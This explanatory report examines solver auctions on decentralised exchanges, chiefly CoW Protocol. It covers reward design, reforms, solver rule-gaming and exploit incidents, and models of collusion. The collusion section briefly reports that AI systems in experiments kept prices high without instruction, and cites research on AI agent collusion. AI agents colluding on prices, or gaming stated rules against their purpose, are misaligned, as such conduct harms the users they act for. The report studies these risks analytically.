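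Real solver markets are concentrated. More than 2,000 addresses had filled UniswapX orders since mid-2023, but only 12 did so in January 2024, and the top three handled about 79% of daily volume. Uniswap Labs had to approve fillers, so set-up costs may not explain all of the concentration. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) gives shares for August 2023 to February 2025. Two trading firms handled over 90% of UniswapX's volume and three solvers handled 80% of 1inch Fusion's, while CoW's largest solver had 25% and the next five about 10% each. These shares measure only the volume each firm won, and a firm that rarely wins can still force others to bid higher.

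So far, keeping solvers out can only hurt the user. The conclusion changes when solvers get in each other's way, for example by competing for the same scarce tokens. In Chitra and colleagues' version of this, a solver chooses an effort level e, which works like checking e random prices and keeping the best. The effort costs α(k)e²/2, where α(k) measures how congested the search becomes with k solvers. Each solver balances the cost against its chance of winning, which leads to:

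α(k) × e × (1 + ek)² = 1.

The user then expects:

e(k − 1)/(1 + e(k − 1)) × ek/(1 + ek).

The table below puts numbers into these equations. In the column without congestion, α is always 0.004. In the other, it is 0.001 × k², so the two columns start from the same point.

| Solvers | User receives, no congestion | User receives, heavy congestion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
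| 5 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Under heavy congestion, three solvers who search hard serve the user better than twenty who barely search. Chitra and colleagues conclude that extra solvers help when α grows more slowly than the number of solvers and hurt when α grows faster. The step from two solvers to three in the table shows that the harm may not start immediately. Chitra and colleagues expect congestion to matter mostly for tokens that are hard to find, and much less for heavily traded ones.

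This result depends on strong assumptions. The model has one order and one pair of tokens, and the solvers' prices are independent draws from the same distribution. Solvers decide whether to enter without knowing how many others have entered. The public exchange can absorb any amount at its quoted price, and the congestion formula is not fitted to market data. The model also leaves out collusion, which is presumably easier among three solvers than among twenty. It shows that restricting entry could help users, but a protocol's designers would first have to measure its solvers' costs.

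### Paying solvers to bid truthfully

CoW tries to remove the motive for shading by paying solvers separately. CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards* describes a method related to the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. In the simplest case, the user receives the winning bid in full, and the protocol pays the winner the difference between that bid and the best rival bid. With several orders and winners, the protocol reruns the auction without a solver's bids and pays that solver the amount by which its bids raised the total. Economists call the general version a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

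Suppose solver B can obtain exactly 24,310 USDC and its closest rival, solver C, bids 24,265. The table shows what solver B earns from several bids. In the last two columns, the reward is capped at 2.43 USDC, half of the protocol's 0.02% fee on this trade.

| Solver B's bid | Kept from the trade | Full reward | Total | Capped reward | Total with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,310 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
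| 24,290 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 2.43 | 22.43 |
| 24,270 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 2.43 | 42.43 |
| 24,260 | loses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a cap, solver B earns 45 USDC from any winning bid, so bidding below its true value gains it nothing and could lose it the auction. The only extra auctions it would win by overbidding are those in which a rival bid more than 24,310, and it would lose money on them. Solver B can therefore bid its true value without guessing what others will bid. *Combinatorial Auctions*, a research note on CoW's forum, presents this as the main purpose of the rewards, since solvers can then put all their effort into finding good prices.

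The cap reverses the incentive, because solver B now earns 40 USDC more, and the user receives 40 less, if B bids 24,270 instead of 24,310. But solver B has to guess solver C's bid to know how low it can bid and still win, as in a first-price auction. A protocol needs some cap because it pays the rewards out of its own money, and a solver with no serious rival could otherwise claim a very large reward. When the note appeared, CoW's cap affected only about 9% of auctions.

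A solver can also win and then fail to settle, often because prices have moved. CoW charges a penalty for this, which discourages solvers from winning with promises they can't keep. The forum post *How penalties affect bidding of solvers* works out what this does to honest bids. Consider a solver with a route that would give the user $10 of surplus and has a 90% chance of working. If the best rival offers r, the solver earns 10 − r when it succeeds and pays r when it fails, so its expected profit is:

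0.9 × (10 − r) − 0.1 × r = 9 − r.

It should therefore bid $9 and keep the remaining dollar as insurance. Limiting the penalty reduces this discount. With a $20 limit, a solver with a $100 route bids about $97.78 instead of $90. For most pairs on Ethereum, CoW now limits the penalty to 0.01% of the order or $20, whichever is lower.

Some penalties punish solvers for bad luck. In a reply to the post, the operators of a solver called Wraxyn reported that 568 of their 5,000 winning bids had failed. In 63 of those cases, CoW's standard submission software had sent a valid transaction too late.

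CoW also pays for accurate quotes, because the quote helps set the user's minimum. It aims to spend 10% of its revenue on these payments. For each order, it pays only for the five quotes closest to the final price, and the payment falls with the square of the error. A quote that was off by 0.1% earns four times as much as one that was off by 0.2%.

### Dividing the gains from a joint trade

When a solver executes several orders together, someone has to decide which users get the savings. CoW's fair combinatorial auction discards any joint bid that gives a user less than the best separate bid would. Canidio and Henneke model how this filter changes the bids.

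In a numerical version of the model, one user wants token J, another wants token K, and both tokens are worth $1. Solver 1 can produce 130 J for the first user but only 100 K for the second. Solver 2 can produce 100 J and 130 K. Either solver can produce 10% more of each token by executing both orders together. Each solver knows its own best figure, but only that the other's is between 100 and 140.

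| Auction | First user | Second user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate auctions | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Batch auction with one winner (one possible split) | $140 | $96.50 | $236.50 |
| Fair combinatorial auction | $110 | $110 | $220 |

In separate auctions, each strong solver only has to match the $100 that its weaker rival can offer, so the users receive $200 in total, although the solvers could have paid $260. A batch auction makes the two solvers compete for the whole batch, which raises the total to $236.50. But the winning solver cares only about the total, so it may divide the money in a way that leaves one user worse off than in a separate auction.

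The filter gives each solver a reason to raise its separate bids. Solver 2's joint bid can offer the first user at most 110 J, so solver 1 bids 110 J on that order alone, and the filter rejects the joint bid. Solver 2 does the same for the second order. Both users now receive more than in separate auctions, but the total is $16.50 lower than in the batch auction. If executing the orders together produced 40% more instead of 10%, neither solver could block the other's joint bid, and the users would receive as much in total as in the batch auction.

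The protection also requires the filter to use the highest separate bids. If it used the second-highest, as in a second-price auction, both solvers could bid zero on the separate orders, and every joint bid would pass the test. Showing solvers the separate bids before they make joint ones doesn't help, because they would then submit uninformative separate bids to avoid helping a rival.

In *CIP-67*, Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues (2025) proposed the new auction to CoW's token holders, who approved it almost unanimously in May 2025. Experiments on past and synthetic auctions had led the team to expect about 33% more processed orders and 25% higher solver rewards, with no change in total surplus. Replaying old bids cannot show how solvers will bid under new rules, so these results don't refute the predicted cost of fairness.

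The filter also weakens solvers' incentive to bid truthfully. In an example from *Combinatorial Auctions*, a solver lowers one of its separate bids from 11 to 10. A rival's joint bid then passes the filter and raises the total surplus from 41 to 46. The solver still wins another order, and its reward rises from 2 to 7, while the user whose order it underbid on receives 10 instead of 11. This requires at least three orders in the same auction, and about 85% of CoW's auctions had only one or two at the time.

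### What happened when CoW changed its rewards

Until December 2025, CoW capped the reward on Ethereum at about 0.012 ETH per auction, or $29 at the example's prices. CoW Protocol's *CIP-74* replaced this with a cap equal to the protocol fees from the winning solution, and added a 0.02% fee on every trade. If that is the only fee, the cap is 20 cents on a $1,000 order and $200 on a $1 million order. The new cap is lower for orders below about $146,000 and higher for larger ones. Solvers objected during the debate, and one calculated from CoW's simulation that the protocol would keep 65–70% of users' fees and leave the rest for all the solvers together.

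Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, followed solvers' daily shares of CoW's volume for 395 days, from March 2025 to March 2026. Zhang measured concentration by squaring each solver's share and adding the squares. A market split equally among five solvers would score 0.2, and a market with only one solver would score 1. Zhang estimated how much the score jumped on the date of the reform, after allowing for existing trends.

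| Order size | Change in concentration | Change without the largest solver |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1,000 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | −0.052 | −0.055 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | +0.025 | 0.000 |
| Above $100,000 | +0.085 | +0.036 |

Small orders spread out across more solvers, and large ones became more concentrated. Zhang attributes this to the new cap, which lets solvers earn more from winning large orders and so favours those with big inventories. The pattern remains when Zhang removes Rizzolver, the largest solver, but the market-wide increase in concentration almost disappears, falling from 0.055 to 0.004. The number of active solvers stayed at about 22, so the reform didn't drive firms out.

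The evidence for the pattern is only suggestive. Four size groups can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring at random, just under the usual 5% threshold. UniswapX, which had not changed its rules, also became more concentrated that month. Its sharpest change came 23 days after CoW's reform and involved a different firm, so Zhang treats it as a separate event. Another test used a fee cut in February 2026, which should have partly reversed the effect for some pairs. The estimate was in the expected direction but too imprecise to confirm the explanation.

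In a sample of 333,264 trades, Zhang found no change in the prices users received, but the study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 basis points (0.07%) or more, which is about 17 USDC on the 10 ETH trade. CoW Protocol's *CIP-74 Retrospective* reports that the protocol's fees rose from about 2 to 5.6 basis points of volume in the first six weeks. Even if users had borne that whole increase, the study could easily have missed it.

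The retrospective also acknowledges that volume fell by more than expected and that rewards for small orders sometimes did not cover solvers' costs. CoW cut the fee to 0.3 basis points for pairs whose prices move together, such as two tokens pegged to the dollar. CoW Protocol's *CIP-85* then changed the rewards again, limiting the reward for winning an auction to half of the protocol's revenue from that auction and setting aside any remainder of that half for solvers that provide a consistent service. CoW estimated that the solver that settled the most small trades had earned 3.3 ETH from them in twelve weeks and would have earned 25.3 ETH under the new scheme.

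Since June 2026, the consistency payment has depended on the surplus in a solver's bids and on how often it settles the orders it wins. In the 10 ETH example, solvers A, B and C offered surpluses of 180, 310 and 265 USDC, so they would receive 24%, 41% and 35% of the credit for that order before the adjustment for settlement. A solver can now earn something for coming second, which rewards the rivals that keep the winner's bid high. One operator objected in the forum thread *Second price auction is broken for small orders since CIP-74*, asking why an advanced solver should share its profits with others whose bids go unused and may not be executable.

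### Whether users get better prices

To measure what solvers add, researchers have to compare each trade with a hypothetical one. Yuminaga and colleagues studied trades from August 2023 to February 2024 in two pairs, WETH against USDC and WETH against PEPE, a joke token. They simulated each swap in the largest Uniswap v2 and v3 pools as they stood at the start of the block, then deducted fees and network costs. Version 2 uses the constant-product rule described earlier. Version 3 lets depositors concentrate their money around the current price, which reduces price impact.

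For USDC, all three intent protocols beat the v2 pool, often by more than 100 basis points on trades above 100 ETH. Their typical gain over the v3 pool was close to zero or slightly negative, and only CoW improved on it consistently. On the largest trades, CoW beat v3 by more than 20 basis points, compared with 5 to 10 for 1inch Fusion and 0 to 10 for UniswapX. For PEPE, solvers easily beat the v3 pool, which held only $2 million to $5 million, but on most trades they improved little on the v2 pool, which held $10 million. An informed user would have chosen the deeper pool, so it is more useful to measure the gain against the better alternative. That gain was usually small except on large trades.

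Bachu, Wan and Moallemi (2024), in *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions*, used a more demanding benchmark. They simulated each trade at the end of the block through Uniswap's own router, which can combine pools. Xia and colleagues report that the study found UniswapX and 1inch Fusion improved prices by an average of 4 to 5 basis points. On the 10 ETH trade, that would be about 10 to 12 USDC.

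Both comparisons cover only the orders that solvers chose to fill. Yuminaga and colleagues point out that their figures also don't account for the time a user waits for a solver, during which the price may get worse. CoW cited their study in 2025 as a reason to expect that its prices would still be better after the new 0.02% fee, although the trades studied were about two years old by then. The protocols were also subsidising their solvers, CoW with 16 million COW tokens a year and 1inch with 10 million 1INCH tokens, so token holders may have paid for part of the better prices.

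## How do solvers meet the rules and still harm the user?

Competition helps users when solvers win by finding better trades, but a solver can also win by exploiting the way CoW scores bids. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting a stated condition in a way that defeats its purpose. CoW's rulebook has grown since 2022, partly because solvers did this and partly because its developers expected them to.

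### Three layers of rules

CoW DAO sorts its rules by who enforces them:

| Enforced by | Main rules | When | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settlement contract | Limit prices; only approved solvers may settle | During the trade | The transaction fails |
| Off-chain software | How to score bids and pick winners; equal prices for orders in one bid that trade the same tokens in the same direction; settle as promised and on time | Before and just after the trade | CoW rejects the bid or suspends the solver |
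| Governance, by vote of token holders | Fair prices; no inflated scores; no misuse of the protocol's money | Afterwards | Repayment, suspension or loss of the bond |

Only the two rules in the top row are impossible for solvers to break. The software relies heavily on what solvers report about themselves. When the autopilot picks a winner, it has each bid's score but does not check that the solver's transaction will match it. It records the bid and the result, and CoW adjusts its weekly payments to correct for any difference. A monitoring program called the circuit breaker also compares settlements with bids. If they don't match, CoW can immediately put the solver on a deny-list, which stops it from settling trades until a person has inspected the case.

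In 2022, marco, harisang and colleagues proposed the governance rules in *CIP-11*, calling them social consensus rules. CoW DAO would announce which behaviour it considered unacceptable, check settlements afterwards, and vote on whether to confiscate ("slash") an offender's bond. The proposal also included an automatic test that required a settlement to buy and sell equal amounts of each token. Solvers objected that pool prices move between the bid and the trade, so honest figures would often fail. Marco and colleagues withdrew the test that July.

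### Promising more than the trade will bring

In 2022, CoW paid the winner of an auction a reward that hardly depended on how much better its bid was. The forum post *"Pennying" as a strategy to win more auctions* explains how solvers took advantage of this. Suppose a user is selling 1 ETH for at least 1,500 USDC, and a solver finds a pool that pays 1,510. The solver promises the user 1,515. The missing 5 USDC comes out of the settlement contract's balance, and CoW charges the solver for it at the end of the week. But the solver receives 85 COW tokens for winning, then worth about $10, so it makes a profit of $5. A rival with a better route, paying 1,513, would have lost the auction.

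It is debatable whether this harms the user. One reply to the post claimed that traders gained nothing, but another corrected it, pointing out that the user does receive 1,515 USDC. The money comes from rewards that CoW had set aside to encourage better solvers. The post's longer-term concern was that solvers would spend their rewards on outbidding each other instead of better software, and that a rich solver could run at a loss until its competitors gave up.

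Another participant blamed the reward. In roughly 1,000 auctions with at least five bids, the runner-up came within $5 of the winner 81% of the time, while the reward was often $9 or more. Taking a loss on the trade to win it was usually cheaper than finding a better route. The participant predicted that solvers would respond to a ban by finding other ways to win trades at a loss.

A ban is also difficult to enforce, because honest solvers often miss their promises slightly when prices move. Suppose one solver delivers $1 less than promised on 99% of its trades and $99 more on the rest, so its average shortfall is zero. Another delivers exactly what it promised on 99% of its trades and $1,000 less on the rest, an average shortfall of $10 a trade. A monitor that checks typical trades would flag the first solver and miss the second.

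CoW DAO banned systematic pennying anyway. Second-price rewards then removed most of the profit, because beating a rival's promise of 1,513 USDC with one of 1,515 earns a solver at most 2 USDC and still costs 5. The ban remains because solvers can still overbid and hope the market moves in their favor before settlement. An older version of CoW DAO's *Solver competition rules* also said that pennying benefits nobody, but the current rulebook omits this.

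### Fake tokens and skipped steps

A bid's score is roughly its total surplus, so a solver could also invent surplus. It could create a token, use a second account to sign an order for it with a minimum close to zero, and fill the order with a million units it made for free. The autopilot drops orders for tokens it cannot price, so the solver would also need to make the token look valuable, perhaps by setting up a pool for it. The contract would accept the trade because the trade meets the fake user's limit price. Wash trading, in which someone trades real tokens between their own accounts, can inflate a score similarly.

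CoW DAO forbids both practices when their only purpose is to raise a score or a reward. The current reward cap also makes them less tempting, because it depends on protocol fees, which a fake user has to pay too.

A simpler way for a solver to harm the user is to leave out something the user asked for. Suppose an order includes a hook that deposits the purchased USDC in a savings contract. A solver that skips the hook pays less in network costs, so it can afford a higher bid, and the trade still meets the limit price. The older rulebook listed this only as an example of malicious behaviour that governance might punish.

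The current rulebook turns most of it into conditions that software can test. The settlement must include a call to the contract the user named, with the same data and at least the computing budget the user specified. Pre-trade hooks must run before the settlement takes the user's tokens. But the solver only has to attempt the call. If the savings contract rejects the deposit, the solver has still followed the rules, even though the USDC was not deposited.

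Allowing this is reasonable because one user's broken hook could otherwise cancel a settlement containing other people's orders. CoW DAO's *HooksTrampoline* describes a separate contract that runs the hooks to prevent such failures and to stop a malicious hook from stealing the protocol's fees.

### The protocol's own money

Those fees collect in the settlement contract between withdrawals, and CoW lets solvers use them as "buffers". If a route requires swapping WETH for USDC in a pool, the solver can instead take the USDC from the buffers and leave the WETH there at the pool's rate. This avoids the network cost of using the pool. But a dishonest solver could take USDC and leave tokens that nobody wants to buy.

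CoW therefore marks which tokens it trusts for this purpose. It also compares the contract's balances before and after each settlement, and solvers have to cover any losses. It generally values a loss at the token's average price over an hour around the trade. Some tokens have no price in any of CoW's sources, so CoW can't value the loss and has to rely on the threat of slashing.

Two of the known losses from the buffers were accidents. The solver Barter joined on January 27, 2023, with a contract called SwapGuard, meant to limit its slippage losses. According to CoW DAO's *CoW Swap Solver Exploit* (2023), Barter used one of its settlements to let SwapGuard withdraw unlimited amounts of DAI, a token pegged to the dollar, from the settlement contract. A flaw in SwapGuard let anyone make it call any other contract. On February 7, an attacker used the flaw to send the DAI to their own accounts,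 apparently after waiting until the last day before CoW's weekly withdrawal. In *CIP-22*, Anna (2023) put the loss at $166,182.97, or seven days of fees.

The settlement contract's checks had all worked, but they specified what users must receive, not which permissions a solver could leave behind. Barter's permission was a side effect that outlasted the transaction, so the attacker could use it later without any user's order. Users lost nothing because their tokens can leave their accounts only through the relayer. The protocol lost its fees, which Barter refunded by the next day. Barter stayed in business and had a 28.2% share among CoW's solvers in figures Blockworks published in 2025.

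Less than two years later, the solver GlueX made much the same mistake. *CIP-55* (Chris and Angelidakis, 2024) describes how GlueX let its own new contract withdraw seven kinds of token from the settlement contract. On November 7, 2024, trading bots used a bug in the new contract to take $76,783 in 67 transactions, most of it in the first five minutes. CoW's core team, the developers who run the protocol day to day, acknowledged the alert within a minute but took 38 minutes to recover.

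Users' money was again safe, and GlueX repaid the loss the next day. Around that time CoW switched from weekly to daily withdrawals, which leaves less to steal, but it still relied on solvers to avoid dangerous permissions. One reply suggested limiting solvers to vetted contracts, which would have closed the gap but made it harder for them to try new routes.

CoW DAO then voted to slash the bond that covered GlueX. GlueX had already repaid the bonding pool, so the slash mostly meant transferring that money from the pool to the protocol. The owner of a bonding pool puts up a deposit to vouch for one or more solvers. A full pool requires $500,000 in dollar-pegged tokens and 1.5 million COW. With the core team's approval, a solver covered by CoW DAO's own pool can instead set up a reduced one, starting with $50,000 and 500,000 COW and doubling both over a year.

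CoW DAO's pool, which several solvers share, covered both Barter and GlueX. Slashing it can therefore hurt solvers that did nothing wrong, unless CoW DAO replaces the money. Chris and Angelidakis suggested that future penalties should exceed the direct loss to account for the stress and work an incident causes, but they did not ask GlueX for more than the direct loss because they had no rule to base it on.

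### Moving surplus from one user to another

When a solver settles two orders together, it can also use one user's money to improve the other's price. In this invented example, both users are buying USDC:

| | Minimum | Obtained from the user's route | Paid to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 24,000 | 24,310 | 24,210 |
| Second user | 5,000 | 5,050 | 5,150 |
| Total surplus | | 360 | 360 |

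The solver has moved 100 USDC from the first user to the second. The contract accepts the trade because both users receive more than their minimums, and the score doesn't change because the total surplus is still 360 USDC. CoW calls this surplus shifting, and its rules forbid it when it is intentional and more than trivial.

Fairness is harder to judge when users trade directly with each other. Suppose one will sell 1 ETH for at least 2,300 USDC and the other will pay at most 2,500. Every price in that range produces the same total surplus of 200 USDC, but a price of 2,300 gives all of it to the buyer. marco and colleagues proposed using the outside market as a guide. If ETH trades at 2,425 elsewhere, a seller who receives 2,300 would have done better without CoW.

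Canidio and Henneke point out that the auctioneer cannot observe what each trader would have received alone, and so cannot work out how to divide the gains from a joint trade. For several years, CoW estimated that amount with a benchmark.

### How CoW computes EBBO

The benchmark is EBBO, short for "Ethereum's Best Bid and Offer". It is modeled on a rule that requires US stockbrokers to compare prices on several exchanges when they trade for ordinary customers. Under EBBO, a user on CoW should receive at least as much as the best route through a listed set of exchanges would have paid. On Ethereum, the list includes Uniswap, Sushiswap and Balancer. A route may go directly from one token to the other or through one intermediate token from a second list, and it may split the order between several such paths.

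*Towards formalizing EBBO rules*, a post on CoW's forum, gives an example in which a user sells 100 WETH for COW. One pool holds 100 WETH and 1 million COW. The user can also go through a third token, GNO, using a pool with 100 WETH and 1,000 GNO and another with 1,000 GNO and 1 million COW. All three pools use the constant-product rule:

| Route | COW received |
|---|---|
| Everything through GNO | about 333,000 |
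| Everything in the direct pool | 500,000 |
| Two thirds direct, one third through GNO | 600,000 |

In the last row, 66.7 WETH buys 400,000 COW directly. The other 33.3 WETH buys 250 GNO, which then buys 200,000 COW. The benchmark is therefore about 600,000 COW minus network costs, so a solver that delivered only 500,000 would owe the user roughly 100,000.

Checking EBBO means finding the best route, so the checker needs a solver of its own. CoW's auctions contained more than 2,000 open orders when the post appeared, too many to compute a benchmark for each before bidding began, so CoW checks the trades after settlement.

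The result also depends on which block the checker uses. Suppose a user received 24,295 USDC, and the best listed route would have paid 24,320 in one block, 24,290 in the next and 24,300 in the one after. The user lost 25 USDC compared with the first block, but there was no violation compared with the second. The original draft of *CIP-52* (Chris, Angelidakis and Henneke, 2024) would have tested every block between the start of the auction and the settlement and used the lowest result. After a forum discussion, the proposal was changed so that the core team picks one moment in that period, and the accused solver may reply with another. One participant had noted that solvers would then search every possible moment for one that clears them.

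### What happens after a violation

CoW's monitors, a user or a rival solver can report a violation within three months. The core team calculates the shortfall and notifies the solver, which has 72 hours to challenge the calculation or repay the user. If the solver challenges it, the team may calculate a new benchmark at the moment the solver chose, and the solver cannot challenge the new benchmark.

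If the solver doesn't pay, CoW puts it on the deny-list and posts the calculation on its forum. After another 72 hours, token holders vote on whether to slash the bond by the amount owed. If they vote no, the solver returns to the auctions. CoW sets no minimum size for a violation, because solvers might otherwise aim to stay just below it.

The solver repays only what the user lost, which is a weak deterrent. If a solver gains s by cheating and monitors catch a fraction p of cases, on average it repays ps and keeps (1 − p)s. To make cheating unprofitable, the payment would have to be at least s/p, or twice the gain if monitors catch half the cases. During the 2022 debate, one participant proposed charging double, and another warned that solvers could otherwise buy the right to be unfair. CoW DAO can punish systematic violations more severely, but it has to decide case by case which ones qualify.

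Solvers also had complaints. One argued on the forum that a solver should not have to hold back a bid that the scoring rules favour, and that CoW should apply its fairness test before choosing the winner. CoW's researchers had other reasons for wanting to move away from EBBO. *Combinatorial Auctions* and the proposal by Angelidakis and colleagues both call it "a significant operational overhead and a centralization factor". Enforcing EBBO includes investigating alerts, calculating routes and handling challenges, and the core team both investigates cases and judges those that don't reach a vote.

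### The CoW AMM trades of 2025

In March 2025, the benchmark failed in a case that attracted a lot of attention. A CoW AMM is a liquidity pool that trades through CoW's auctions and can receive surplus as a user does. One solver had been settling users' orders together with trades by these pools and giving the pools too much of the surplus. *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs*, a statement on CoW's forum, analyses a trade in which a user sold WETH for cbBTC, a token backed by bitcoin:

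| Result | cbBTC |
|---|---|
| EBBO benchmark | 25.97 |
| What the user received | 29.6442 |
| A good route on Uniswap | 29.67 |

The solver beat the benchmark by 14%, but the user would have got a slightly better price on Uniswap. The Uniswap route was more complex than those the EBBO rules covered. *Towards formalizing EBBO rules* had warned that the benchmark would miss bad prices for tokens that needed extra steps to trade.

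CoW therefore had to rely on the rule against surplus shifting. An automatic test for surplus shifting had existed since *CIP-11*, but in some cases its result was not well defined, so people had to interpret it. CoW's monitors had raised alerts about some of these trades, but the core team was too busy to investigate them in time. The team began a review on March 24, several days before the issue became public on X.

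In the cbBTC trade, CoW specified the user's minimum and a benchmark, but no automatic rule determined how to divide any amount above them. As a result, the user received less and the pool's depositors gained. CoW asked the solver to repay at least 0.026 cbBTC (about 0.862 ETH), based on the better Uniswap route, though the pool had gained far more. In several other cases the solver returned the whole amount it had shifted, so the compensation depended partly on which comparison the team chose.

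### What the 2025 auction still leaves to people

The fair combinatorial auction, which CoW adopted soon afterwards, uses solvers' separate bids as its benchmark, so its filter doesn't need a list of exchanges or permitted routes. If any solver had offered the cbBTC buyer 29.67 on that order alone, the filter would have rejected the joint bid. Angelidakis and colleagues expected this to make the EBBO rules "almost obsolete".

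CoW's 2026 rulebook still includes the rules. A likely reason is that the filter works only if somebody submits a good separate bid. *Towards formalizing EBBO rules* identified weak competition and joint bids as the two main causes of violations. If technical problems leave only one solver bidding on an order, the filter has no competing bid to compare with that solver's.

The filter also gives solvers something new to exploit. During the debate on the proposal, one solver pointed out that a rival could submit separate bids that assume a very low priority fee, the extra payment that gets a transaction into a block quickly. The lower cost allows a higher bid, which could disqualify someone else's joint bid, even though a transaction with such a low fee is more likely to fail. CoW's team agreed, but said this was already possible under the old auction. It did not plan to set a minimum fee,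 and advised solvers to protect themselves by submitting several bids.

CoW has also kept a rule against "other malicious behavior", which lets it slash a solver for intentionally harming users or the protocol in ways the rulebook doesn't list. Its contract can enforce a limit price exactly, but to keep trades fair above that price, CoW still depends on monitors to flag suspicious trades, people to judge them, and deposits to pay for the damage.

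## Do competing solvers collude?

CoW's auction and rewards protect users only if solvers compete. Solvers acting together could keep most of the surplus without breaking any rule the settlement contract enforces. There seems to be no proven case of such collusion in an intent market, but a limit-price check would not reveal it, and in experiments AI systems have kept prices high without being told to.

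### Four explanations for low bids

If users keep receiving little more than their minimum, there are four possible explanations, which people often confuse. With solvers B and C from the 10 ETH trade, they would look like this:

| Situation | What B and C do |
|---|---|
| Explicit bidding ring | They agree in private that C will not bid, and B pays C for staying out |
| Common ownership | One company owns both and decides both bids |
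| Tacit coordination | They never communicate, but each bids low because it expects a higher bid to start a bidding war |
| Concentration | B wins most auctions because it finds better trades than C |

*Toward a General Model for Proposer Selection Mechanism Design*, a forum post about choosing who may propose Ethereum's blocks, describes a first-price auction in which the bidders collude. The strongest bidder submits a tiny bid and the others bid zero. The post proves that, in its model, no mechanism that makes participants compete can also be collusion-proof, because the participants can always agree off the blockchain to enter only the most capable one, who pays the minimum and shares the savings.

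Owning several solvers can be profitable even without a bidding ring if a protocol rewards each solver for taking part. *CIP-Draft: Performance and Consistency Rewards*, a 2026 proposal on CoW's forum, includes an option to divide 12 points per order equally among the four best bidders. An owner with three solvers in the top four would collect nine points instead of three. Another option credits each solver with what its bids add, after allowing for how often the others take part. In the draft's example, the best solver earns a credit of 1.15. If its owner entered an identical second solver, each would add only about 0.12, because the other would usually be there anyway. Together they would earn 0.23, less than the one solver would earn alone.

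Concentration involves no coordination. Zhang found that the top solver's share of CoW's volume rose from 29.6% to 39.5% after the December 2025 reform, with no detectable change in users' prices.

### How a ring passes the check

Suppose only solvers B and C can fill the 10 ETH order. B can obtain 24,310 USDC for the ETH and C can obtain 24,265. If they compete in a first-price auction and know roughly what the other can offer, B has to bid just over 24,265. If C agrees to stay out, B can bid 24,000, the minimum the user signed, and has 310 USDC to share with C. The contract settles the trade because the bid meets the minimum. The user receives about 265 USDC less than if C had competed, and neither the starting state s nor the final state s′ shows that C withheld a bid.

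CoW's EBBO benchmark would probably catch this crude version, since B's route runs through public pools. A more careful ring would match the benchmark and keep only the extra value from its private inventory. It could keep the most on tokens that trade mainly outside the exchanges the benchmark covers.

A ring could also lower the user's minimum, because users base it on a quote from solvers. If all the quoting solvers belonged to the ring, they could quote 24,100 USDC instead of 24,240. With a 1% slippage tolerance, the user would then sign a minimum of 23,859 USDC, and the contract would enforce exactly that lower minimum.

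### When holding back pays

Solvers can keep their bids low without an agreement if each expects to earn less overall by offering the user slightly more than the others do. Suppose n equally good solvers could each deliver a surplus S in every auction. If they all bid the user's minimum and win equally often, each earns S/n per auction on average. A solver that bids slightly more wins all of S once, but from then on the others compete fully and nobody earns anything, a threat known as a grim trigger.

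Write δ for the weight a solver gives to profit in the next auction compared with profit in this one. Holding back pays if the future profit at stake is at least as large as the one-time gain from undercutting:

δ/(1 − δ) × S/n ≥ S − S/n, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

CoW's auctions are only seconds apart, so the discount factor δ depends mainly on the chance that collusion survives until the next auction, and hardly at all on solvers' impatience. If each auction carries a 1% chance that a newcomer or an investigation ends the collusion, δ is 0.99, which is high enough to sustain it among ten solvers, or even among the 22 or so active on CoW.

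Collusion is harder to sustain if the other solvers need several auctions to notice that someone is undercutting them. If they need L auctions, the condition becomes δᴸ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Orders also differ in size, so an unusually valuable one may be worth more than the future profits a solver would lose by undercutting. The last two columns below assume that δ is 0.99, and the final one also assumes that the others notice undercutting at once.

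| Solvers | Minimum δ | Longest delay before the others notice | Largest order that doesn't tempt anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 68 auctions | 99 times the usual surplus |
| 3 | 0.67 | 40 auctions | 49 times |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 auctions | 11 times |
| 22 | 0.95 | 4 auctions | 4.7 times |

Frequent auctions and a small number of solvers make collusion easier. Public settlements can help too, because colluding solvers would notice within minutes if one of them undercut the others. But as a participant in the forum thread *A Vickrey style auction mechanism for the solver competition* pointed out, outsiders can also see which batches earn unusual profits and compete for them.

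The calculation assumes that solvers are identical. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar grim-trigger model to show that differences between sellers can make collusion harder to sustain. A less patient seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot credibly threaten to punish a cut.

### First-price and second-price rules

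A ring can also target CoW's second-price rewards, which rise when the runner-up bids less. If solver C doesn't bid and solver B bids its full 24,310 USDC, the user gets an excellent price, but B's reward rises from 45 USDC to 310 USDC.

| Rule | Who pays for the ring | Can C gain by cheating on B? |
|---|---|---|
| First price | The user | Yes, by bidding 24,001 and keeping 264 |
| Second price, no cap | The protocol | No, C would have to beat 24,310 and lose about 45 |
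| Second price, reward capped at 2.43 | Almost entirely the user | Yes, as under first price |

An uncapped second-price ring is therefore more stable, because B can bid its full value and leave C nothing to gain by breaking the deal. Under the cap, a ring must bid low to gain more than a couple of dollars. Bidding low moves the loss to the user but also gives every member a reason to cheat.

Participants in the Vickrey thread did not see collusion as a reason to prefer either rule. One argued that solvers who can coordinate to inflate a second-price bonus could inflate their margins by the same amount under first price. They also expected competition to solve the problem, since a single defector would "pick up all the batches instantly". In the uncapped case above, however, C could not do that.

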